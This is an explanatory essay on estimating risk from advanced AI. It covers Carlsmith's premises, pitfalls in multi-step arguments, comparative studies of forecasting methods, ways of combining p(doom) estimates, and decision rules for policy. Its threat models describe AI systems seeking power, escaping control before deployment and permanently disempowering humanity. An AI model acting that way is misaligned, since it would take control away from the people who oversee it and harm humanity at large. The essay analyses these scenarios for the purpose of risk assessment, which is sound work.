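The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position in between in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That seems fair, since the evidence points to faster progress but few people have been able to examine it.

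### Carlsmith's six premises

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive don't measure how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, divided one catastrophe scenario into six premises. The scenario involves AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He gave each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

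| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
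| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5% by 2070. By 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Faster progress towards powerful AI can't explain the whole increase in this calculation. Even if the first two premises were certain, multiplying the probabilities would give only 9.9%, so at least one of the later probabilities must also have gone up.

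Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates of the risk ranging from less than one in 100,000 to more than 75%. Open Philanthropy later commissioned superforecasters to assess the same premises, and their typical estimate was around 1% or lower. Everyone had read the same argument, but its six-part structure did little to bring their estimates closer.

### Errors in multi-step arguments

It is easy to forget that the probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise is the chance that humanity loses power if AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who pictures today's world instead might say 10%, which would cut the final answer from 5.1% to 1.3%. A reader estimating this probability has to consider both that people would have learned from the damage that the problem is harder than many had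 hoped, and that they would have had a warning, which might make them more likely to stop AI systems from taking power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that breaking an event into a long chain of stages pushes down estimates of its probability, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. With a 50% chance at each, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. Trump became the candidate. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the calculation didn't allow for the fact that a candidate who has survived four stages has a better chance at the next.

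Reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes this worse. Someone who never rates a premise above 80% can't give a six-premise argument more than about 26%, whatever the evidence. To reach 77% on Carlsmith's argument, she would need to average about 96% per premise. Listing what must go right to avoid catastrophe, as the concerned group did in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, raises the estimated risk instead. Asking the same person to estimate the risk both ways would at least show whether her answers are consistent.

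Yudkowsky's objection is a reason to check the later premises with particular care, but it doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe is high. Some events require several unlikely things to happen, and multiplying the probabilities is then correct.

Carlsmith's product also covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out, for example, the use of AI to make a biological weapon and AI systems that escape control before anyone deploys them. If the other routes together had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would rise from 5% to about 8%. Treating the product as the whole risk from AI therefore understates that risk, just as leaving tsunamis out of a fault tree understates the risk of an accident.

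A vivid story can push estimates in the other direction. In an experiment from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any flood that fit the second description would also fit the first. The extra detail made the disaster easier to imagine.

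The same could happen to readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes the approach to superhuman AI in detail and has two endings. If a story has 20 details, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is 12%. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for such AI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers had presumably taken the title as a prediction.

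Detail makes a scenario easier to grade because readers can compare its specific predictions with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, which they later revised to 75%. The acceleration they inferred from METR's November report was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Putting the disagreements in one diagram

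Carlsmith's list has only one path to catastrophe, but people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about which paths exist. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) tried to include all of these paths in one diagram, which resembles a Bayesian network. Its nodes are disputed claims, such as how fast AI will improve or whether a trained system will develop goals of its own, and its outputs are the likelihoods of several kinds of failure. A person who rejects one claim can change that node and see how much the outputs change.

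The project's researchers thought it was too early to ask experts for most of the numbers, because experts disagreed about what the terms meant. Asking when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is of little use if some respondents reject the concept. The researchers therefore tested a simpler exercise, in which people sort cards labelled with terms from the field into groups and explain their choices. They hoped this would show where two experts were using one word for different things.

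This groundwork is useful, and it addresses a problem that also affects surveys. But as with other large networks, most of the probabilities would be guesses. The project has been more helpful for laying out arguments than for producing estimates.

### What readers can dispute and watch

Models of timelines and catastrophe, like SaferAI's models, have explicit premises that critics can dispute one at a time, while a bare forecast does not. Two readers of Carlsmith might agree on every premise except the third and the fifth. If one gives both premises 40% and the other gives them 90% and 80%, multiplying the probabilities of all the premises yields 5% for the first reader and 23% for the second. They then know to discuss how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power, and whether people could stop power-seeking AI in time.

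Timeline models also give people trends to check. Cotra's critics could compare her growth rates with new data every year, and anyone can now see whether the speed-up at Anthropic continues and whether it appears at other companies. If Anthropic's progress in mid-2027 is still only about twice its historical rate, that would count against the forecasts of November 2026 long before 2028.

The catastrophe models are much harder to test against evidence. Developments in AI may soon settle Carlsmith's first two premises, and laboratory tests can provide some evidence on the third. But no one could confirm the fourth until a trillion dollars of damage had occurred, or the fifth until it was too late to act on the answer.

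## Studies that test the methods on the same questions

No one can yet check Carlsmith's 5% estimate against an outcome, but researchers have compared market prices, judgements and models on questions that were soon answered. Those questions concern elections, psychology experiments, wind farms, epidemics and the weather, so the method that did best on them may do worse at predicting an unprecedented disaster. Someone choosing a method therefore needs to know why it did best, as well as how often.

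### Markets against polls

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment within the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities in a "prediction poll", alone or in teams. Both groups forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The experiment excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

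Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. The team polls became more accurate than the markets only after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters, and adjusted the average to correct its typical errors. Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, says in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the polls then had 10–20% less error than the markets.

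Poll organisers have to make such adjustments because a simple average gives outdated forecasts the same weight as new ones. Suppose ten people give a prime minister a 50% chance of losing office. Then a scandal breaks, and only two of them notice and raise their forecasts to 80%. The average rises to 56%. In a market, those two could keep buying until the price approached 80 cents, whatever the other eight did. A poll organiser can also reach 80% by averaging only the most recent fifth of the forecasts, and can then extremize the result, for example by raising the odds to the power 1.5, which turns 80% into 89%.

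Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, used both these settings for teams of ordinary forecasters. They also gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one. They chose the settings that had worked best in earlier seasons, which an organiser with no record of outcomes couldn't do.

In the 2017 study, the polls had their biggest advantage over the market early in questions that took a long time to resolve. In the last few weeks of a question, the market was about as accurate as the polls. The traders used play money, so they gave up no interest by waiting, but money tied up in a slow question wasn't available for other bets. That may have caused a mild version of the long-horizon bias found in real-money markets.

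The 2024 study covered another 136 questions and added superforecasters. It also used an automated trader that always offers to buy or sell and moves the price after each trade. In a separate randomised test with more than 1,300 people, markets with an automated trader had been more accurate than markets in which people trade only with each other, especially on questions that attracted few traders. The table gives Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where a constant forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

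| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll, adjusted | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Using superforecasters improved the score by about 21%, while the difference between markets and polls could easily be due to chance. Even a simple average of the superforecasters' poll answers scored 15% better than the ordinary crowd's adjusted answers. The comparison between the two superforecaster groups is less reliable, because some people chose their group and most of the others stayed with the method they knew.

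Atanasov acknowledges that results from play money don't settle how a large market with real stakes would perform. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters had a better average Brier score (0.135, against 0.159 for Polymarket) and did better on 76% of days. However, Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and chose the test itself. The test's 1,756 daily forecasts also provide much less evidence than 1,756 independent forecasts would, since many of them concern the same meeting.

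Heavy trading doesn't guarantee a good price either. *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) examines Intrade's election markets around the release of opinion polls. Trading jumped after each release, but many of the new trades came from inexperienced traders. Prices became less efficient and stayed that way until experienced traders arrived some hours later.

An organiser can also use both methods. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining prices with people's stated beliefs gave more accurate forecasts than prices alone, so prices evidently don't fully reflect what traders know.

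### Which experiments will replicate

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which researchers forecast whether repeating 103 published experiments in psychology, economics and other social sciences would give the same results. The same people answered a survey and then traded on the outcomes for up to two weeks, using tokens that the organisers later exchanged for money.

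| | Market | Survey average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of success or failure | 73% | 66% |
| Average gap between forecast and outcome | 0.384 | 0.423 |
| Average forecast chance of success | 63% | 61% |

Both methods were too optimistic, since only 49% of the findings replicated. The difference in the number of correct predictions could be due to chance, but the market's average gap between forecast and outcome was smaller by a statistically significant amount. Part of that advantage came from the market's more extreme forecasts. When Gordon and colleagues counted each survey answer as a vote for success or failure, the survey's gap fell to 0.39, almost level with the market's. The traders had also already thought about each question when they answered the survey.

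Predicting replication from p-values alone would have taken much less work than running a market and might have been as accurate. A finding's p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. About 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. These rates imply that a person who predicted success only for findings with the low p-values would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the market.

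*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports a direct test of this idea. Organisers set each contract's opening price from the original p-value, and these prices classified 76% of the results correctly. The final prices classified 69% correctly, and the survey averages 72%. The margins of error are wide, so trading may not have made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it improved them.

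Forecasters do much worse without an earlier result to rely on. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 researchers forecast tests of 22 new hypotheses, and neither their trades nor their survey answers gave much evidence that they could predict the results. The sample is too small to prove that they couldn't. Still, the original studies' p-values may explain much of the success in predicting replications, and a new hypothesis has no p-value before it is tested.

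### Energy costs: experts against learning curves

Buyers and governments need to know what solar panels or wind turbines will cost in ten years. They can ask engineers or extend the trend in past costs. The best-known trend is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who proposed it in 1936. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−w)

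C₀ is the cost when cumulative production is Q₀, and C is the cost when it is Q. The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, equals 1 − 2^(−w). With a learning rate of 20%, quadrupling cumulative production cuts a cost of $100 to $64.

Under Moore's law, in the general form that forecasters use, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year instead. The two laws agree if production grows steadily. For example, when cumulative production doubles every two years, a 20% learning rate is the same as a fall in cost of about 10.6% a year. If a government subsidy speeds up production, only Wright's law predicts that cost will fall faster.

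The models can also give a range. In a simple version, the forecaster measures how much yearly changes in the logarithm of cost have varied and assumes that future changes will vary as much. If the logarithm has fallen by 0.1 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the median cost after ten years is 37% of today's, with a 90% range of 22% to 62%. The range would be wider if the forecaster allowed for error in the measured trend.

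Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested four such models against experts on six energy technologies. They started the models at various past dates and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC.

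The experts' main weakness was overconfidence, which *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes as common in expert forecasts of technology. A model's range is calculated directly from how much the past data varied, whereas an expert has to judge how wrong she might be.

For five of the six technologies, the methods' median forecasts were too high. Meng and colleagues think policy, social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the five errors had a shared cause and are closer to one piece of evidence than five. They also warn that a test on a few related technologies, over ten years at most, doesn't show that models generally beat experts.

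Onshore wind shows how a stable trend can suddenly speed up. According to a technical brief from Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, costs fell far faster than experts surveyed in 2015 had expected, and even their "low-cost" estimates, to which they gave a 10% chance, were too high. The brief puts the learning rate over the following five years at 35–46%, two to four times the long-term rate, so a forecaster who relied on the long-term rate would also have been too pessimistic. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues report in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* that by 2020, experts expected future costs to be half of what their predecessors had forecast in 2015.

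A learning curve also depends on what counts as experience. Suppose manufacturers have built 50 units each of two designs and then build another 150 of one of them. If they learn only from building that design, their experience with it has doubled twice, and a 20% learning rate cuts its cost by 36%. If they learn equally from both designs, their experience has grown from 100 units to 250, and the cost falls by only 26%. *The structure of technological learning* finds that reasonable choices of this kind lead to very different forecasts for equipment that makes hydrogen from water, even with the same learning rate.

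New technologies have too little history to fit a learning curve, but expert judgement can fill part of the gap. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts to judge two observable traits of a technology, how complex its design is and how much it must be altered for each customer. They then forecast its costs using the learning rates of past technologies with similar traits. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

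### COVID-19: people against epidemic models

People did better when the trend was changing quickly. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths, up to four weeks ahead, between October 2020 and March 2021. The 32 volunteers, about half of them self-described experts, gave a full probability distribution for each forecast. The researchers compared the volunteers' combined forecasts with the median forecast of about five models from other teams, and with two models of their own.

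They graded everyone with a score that penalises wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome. The table divides each score for forecasts two weeks ahead by the other teams' combined score, so a figure below 1 is better.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Model that extends the current growth of the epidemic | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that predicts deaths from earlier cases | Not applicable | 1.22 |
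| Other teams' models, combined | 1 | 1 |

News reports help explain the volunteers' success in forecasting cases. Germany announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and soon tightened its rules on who could get a test. No one predicted the November peak, but the volunteers adjusted fastest afterwards. The model that extended current growth kept projecting rising infections and greatly overshot.

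Deaths are easier to calculate. If 2% of people who test positive die, typically three weeks later, 100,000 cases this week mean about 2,000 deaths in three weeks. A model can apply the delay and the death rate exactly, while a person has to estimate the relationship by eye from two charts. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people are good at anticipating changes that are hard to model but poor at judging the exact relationship between cases and deaths.

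The volunteers were badly overconfident about cases. Their 90% ranges contained the true number only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. They still scored best because their central forecasts were closer. The typical volunteer submitted forecasts only once, and the only people who contributed every week were two of the researchers.

One winter in two countries is too little evidence for a general rule, particularly since a few large misses strongly affected the averages. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a follow-up from summer 2021, people and models did about equally well on both cases and deaths. The researchers also asked people to forecast how many others each infected person would infect, then used a model to turn those forecasts into cases and deaths. This worked as well as direct forecasting for cases but worse for deaths, so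 combining human judgement with a model doesn't necessarily improve on using either alone.

Bosse and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people forecast two American flu seasons better than models but were slightly worse at forecasting chikungunya, a disease that had only just reached the Americas. One outbreak is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that human judgement works best when the danger is new.

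A policymaker also has to know whether a forecast already takes her decisions into account. If forecasters predict few deaths because they expect a lockdown, she would be wrong to conclude that she doesn't need one. A model can calculate what would happen without a lockdown, though its builders can't easily check that answer if the government imposes one.

### Weather futures and climate models

Energy companies can insure against a mild winter or a cool summer with weather futures, contracts whose payout depends on the temperature in a given city. If traders expect warming, the prices of contracts on hot weather should rise over the years. In *Market Expectations of a Warming Climate*, Schlenker and Taylor (2019) compared futures prices for eight American cities from 2001 to 2020 with climate models and weather-station records.

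The published version, Schlenker and Taylor (2021), *Market expectations of a warming climate*, reports that the long-term trend in prices was similar to the trends in the models and in the records. Where the trends differed between places and times of year, prices followed the models more closely than the local records. That is a sensible way to trade, because twenty Februaries in one city are too few to separate a climate trend from ordinary variation.

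Traders also used information that the models lacked. In the north-eastern United States, prices for February reflected cooling from the polar vortex, a mass of Arctic air that sometimes spreads south. Scientists had found this effect too recently for the older climate models to include it.

Neither method beat the other in this study. Prices probably matched the models partly because traders relied on climate science, so the match isn't independent confirmation that the models are right. The prices also came from only 10 to 30 days before the weather they covered, according to BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change*, so traders could price the contracts correctly every year without having any view on how hot 2080 will be.

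### Conditions for a first catastrophe

Frequent feedback helped forecasters in several of these studies, but forecasters get none on a catastrophe that has never happened. An organiser can also use feedback to select forecasters and correct their forecasts. The COVID-19 volunteers' 90% ranges for cases two weeks ahead contained the actual number 55% of the time. If their errors followed a bell curve, making the ranges about 2.2 times as wide would have raised that to about 90%. An organiser can't calculate a similar correction for someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe between 1% and 5%, because there are no outcomes to compare with the range.

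Models have an advantage when trends are stable, and AI has some trends that they can extend, such as growth in computing power. In the 2022 risk tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that continued current trends. But trends in AI's capabilities don't measure how often it causes disasters.

Liquid trading is the condition furthest from being met. Traders in weather futures were paid within weeks, but a contract on a large public disaster might take decades to settle, and the disaster might leave no one alive to collect. An automated trader would keep quoting a price, but it can't give informed people a reason to wait for the payout.

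An organiser polling people about extinction can use some good aggregation methods, such as dropping outdated forecasts and leaving out people who do badly on other questions. But the weights and adjustments that let polls beat markets came from hundreds of resolved questions about politics, and she would have to assume that they also work for extinction. Sievert and colleagues' approach also needs past cases. To apply it to accidents, researchers would need to know the design traits and accident rates of earlier technologies and decide which of those technologies resemble AI.

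## Comparing and combining estimates of risk from advanced AI

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) collects guesses of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, informally called "p(doom)". They range from 0%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky. People also compare figures that cover different periods and disasters, which can make disagreements look larger or smaller than they are.

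### One scale for different periods

Estimates for different periods can be compared by converting them to yearly hazard rates. A probability P over T years gives an average rate of −ln(1 − P)/T. If the disaster is extinction and investors believe the estimate, it should raise bond yields by the same amount. For a 3% chance by 2100, stated in 2022, the rate is −ln(0.97)/78, which is 0.00039 a year, or about 4 basis points. The table shows four estimates converted this way; the forecasters did not make these conversions themselves.

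| Estimate | Years covered | Yearly hazard | Added to yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament: 0.38% by 2100 | 78 | 0.005% | 0.5 basis points |
| Median expert in the same tournament: 3% by 2100 | 78 | 0.04% | 4 basis points |
| Carlsmith in 2022: 10% by 2070 (he said "more than") | 48 | 0.22% | 22 basis points |
| A hypothetical pessimist: 20% within ten years | 10 | 2.2% | 220 basis points |

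Bond yields can't show which of the first three estimates is right. Even if all of the experts' 3% risk fell within the next 30 years, it would add only 10 basis points to a 30-year yield, and economists don't know to within 25 basis points what real yields would be without AI.

The pessimist's view would be much easier to detect in real yields. The ten-year real yield was 2.78% in late November 2026. If 2.2 percentage points of that were compensation for extinction risk, less than 0.6 points would remain for impatience, growth and everything else. Investors as a group therefore probably don't expect a risk that large.

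### Different disasters

The tournament's figures are for extinction, while Carlsmith's is for humanity permanently losing power, which people might survive. The 22 basis points therefore apply only if bonds would then be worthless to their holders. The LEAP panel's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 0.07% a year, but this risk might lower yields because survivors would need their savings. The main AI Impacts question has no deadline, so nobody can convert its 10% median into a yearly rate.

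An event that kills everyone also kills more than a tenth of humanity, so a consistent forecaster must give the death of more than a tenth of humanity at least as high a probability as extinction. Someone who puts extinction at 3% may therefore agree completely with someone who puts the death of more than a tenth of humanity at 5%.

### When estimates borrow from one another

In March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points, according to Growiec and Prettner. The median expert in the 2022 tournament had also said 3%. The tournament's results had been public for years, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked independently. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, warn that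 published medians can anchor later forecasters, particularly when reciprocal scoring rewards people for guessing one another's answers. Estimates could then converge even if forecasters had learned nothing new about the risk.

Estimates from markets, forecasters and models draw on one another. SaferAI's models use expert guesses about uplift, and Carlsmith's percentages are his own judgements. Superforecasters read Carlsmith's argument before giving their figures, and traders can read all of this work. If the errors in three such estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, together they provide about as much information as 1.15 independent estimates.

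A model can even reproduce a forecast by design. Growiec and Prettner split the risk into the chance that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and, if they don't, that it later goes wrong and can't be corrected (p₄):

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

To illustrate the superforecasters' view, the paper sets these inputs at 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, which gives exactly 0.38%. The inputs were chosen to match the tournament's figure, and the paper describes them as only illustrations. But a reader who saw 0.38% in both the tournament and an economic model could easily count it twice.

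### Averaging 0.1% and 10%

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 10%. The average of the two probabilities is 5.05%. An organiser can instead average the odds, usually with a geometric mean. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 9, and the square root of 999 × 9 is about 95, so the combined odds are about 1 to 95. That is a probability of 1.04%, roughly a fifth of the first average.

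| First forecast | Second forecast | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 10.05% | 1.56% |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 5.00% | 0.03% |

The highest forecast largely determines the simple average. The geometric mean is very sensitive to the lowest forecast, and a single forecast of 0% makes it zero.

A simple average suits someone who thinks one of the forecasters is right but can't tell which. The geometric mean of their odds makes more sense if both have misjudged the same evidence in opposite directions. If a new test result doubles everyone's odds, it also doubles the geometric mean, so the result is the same whether the forecasters update before or after the organiser combines their answers.

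In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In an online discussion of the essay, *Dissolving AI risk*, one participant calls the geometric mean of odds a sound default for this problem but accepts there is also a reasonable case for simple averages.

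There is a strong case for using simple averages when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Suppose there is a 60% chance that we live in a world where the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that we live in one where it is 20%. The risk is probably 1%, but a government that can't tell which world it is in faces an overall risk of 8.6%, nearly all of it from the more dangerous world.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

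The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They argue that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a well-supported theory or a record of good forecasts, and that those forecasting extinction from AI have none of these.

Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable record for AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal writes that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current technology.

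Without such a basis, forecasts vary widely even among people who have studied the subject. A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction at least a 12% chance, and another quarter gave it 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether she exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, showing which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. These totals are higher than necessary, because luck would affect both forecasters alike if they answered the same questions. About 100,000 questions would then be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Even 1,000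 is far more questions about rare disasters than any tournament could ask.

They also think scoring pushes estimates up, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning about the opposite bias on Metaculus, where forecasters can safely predict survival because points won't matter if everybody dies. We don't know which effect is larger.

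Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. The objection seems right, because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument undermines confident low estimates as much as confident high ones.

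In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends using probabilities in policy and discloses that she works for Metaculus. According to a summary of the paper, stated probabilities let people see who has been right about AI progress, and they complement methods such as scenario planning.

A decision about whether to reduce a risk implies a judgement about its probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose a government could pay $5 billion for safety tests that would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a fifth. The tests are worth the money if the chance without them is above 0.25%. A government that refuses to pay is acting as if the chance is lower, unless it doubts that the tests would work or has a better use for the money. Officials don't need to know the probability precisely, only whether it is above or below 0.25%.

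### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes two figures that separate evidence from ignorance. He gives the example of someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Because she has seen one star, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Because two sides are blank, the chance could be as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. If asked for a single probability, she might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides she has seen. The gap between Belief and Plausibility would close if she saw the other three sides.

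To assess AI risk, an expert divides 100% among certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Belief is the share assigned to catastrophe, and Plausibility is that share plus the share assigned to ignorance. In Lohn's worked example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and an analyst has to decide what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

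| Meaning of the remainder | Way of combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |
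| The same, for experts who have read the same articles | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

If the belief that each expert doesn't assign to catastrophe is treated as certainty of no catastrophe, multiplying the two experts' shares gives 3% for both expecting catastrophe, 68% for both expecting none, and 29% for the experts contradicting each other. Dempster's rule discards the 29% and rescales the remaining 71% to total 100%, which raises the 3% to 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the 29% as ignorance.

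Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%. It treats the experts as independent sources and in effect starts from even odds, so any estimate below 50% counts as evidence against catastrophe. Someone who uses Bayes' theorem and thinks the chance is 1% before hearing from the experts should treat both estimates as evidence for catastrophe, which raises the chance to 81%. Most experts on AI risk have read much of the same material, so neither result is a sensible summary of their views. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for such cases.

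Lohn also shows that people who state very different probabilities might agree about the evidence for catastrophe. In the debate between AI sceptics and concerned experts, the sceptics put the probability at about 0.1% and the concerned group at about 25%. Both estimates would be consistent with a Belief of 0.05% if the sceptics were 50% certain of no catastrophe and the concerned group 0.15% certain, with ignorance making up the rest. The two groups would then disagree about the evidence for safety. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the participants for their Belief or how certain they were of no catastrophe.

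Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that experts would still be putting numbers on something they can't know. Plausibility is also high for anything people know little about, so it is a poor guide to which danger deserves money. Still, his practical advice takes almost no extra effort. He recommends that officials who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is, and how strong the evidence against it is.

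### Choosing a policy that works across the range

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making, which starts with the available policies rather than a best estimate of the risk. Analysts calculate how each policy would perform in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for a policy that does acceptably well across those futures.

Suppose the government considering safety tests could also pause AI development, which would cost $1 trillion in lost growth and cut the risk by four-fifths. The table adds the cost of each policy to the expected damage, in billions of dollars.

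| Chance of the disaster | Do nothing | Tests | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 13 | 1,002 |
| 1% | 100 | 85 | 1,020 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 805 | 1,200 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,605 | 1,400 |

Testing is the cheapest policy at any risk from 0.25% to about 17%, so officials who disagree tenfold about the probability could still agree on it. It is also the safest choice for someone who refuses to pick a probability, because at worst it costs $205 billion more than the best policy at the same level of risk, compared with $600 billion for doing nothing and $992 billion for a pause.

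This method still depends on probabilities, because analysts choose which levels of risk to include in the futures they compare. If they add a future with a 50% risk, testing could cost $2 trillion more than a pause, and the pause becomes the safest choice by the same standard. The effect of each policy is also uncertain. If testing cut the risk by only a fiftieth, it would be worth its cost only at risks above 2.5%.

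### When a tenfold difference matters

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much extinction risk a planner who wants to maximise human welfare should accept in return for an AI boom. In one set of scenarios, the economy grows by 1.75% a year if people stay in control. If AI takes over, it either kills everyone immediately or makes the economy grow by 30% a year indefinitely. The acceptable risk depends mostly on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. These results assume that the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

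| γ | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The planner should allow the takeover if γ is 0.7 or 1 and refuse it if γ is 1.5 or 2, whether the risk is 1% or 10%. When γ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and in the model, people today are so close to it that even unlimited wealth would make their lives only slightly better.

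That closeness is an assumption. The model's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as someone whose life is, in the model, no better than death. If the ratio were 47, the acceptable risk with γ at 1.5 would be about 9%, so a 1% risk would be acceptable and a 10% risk would not.

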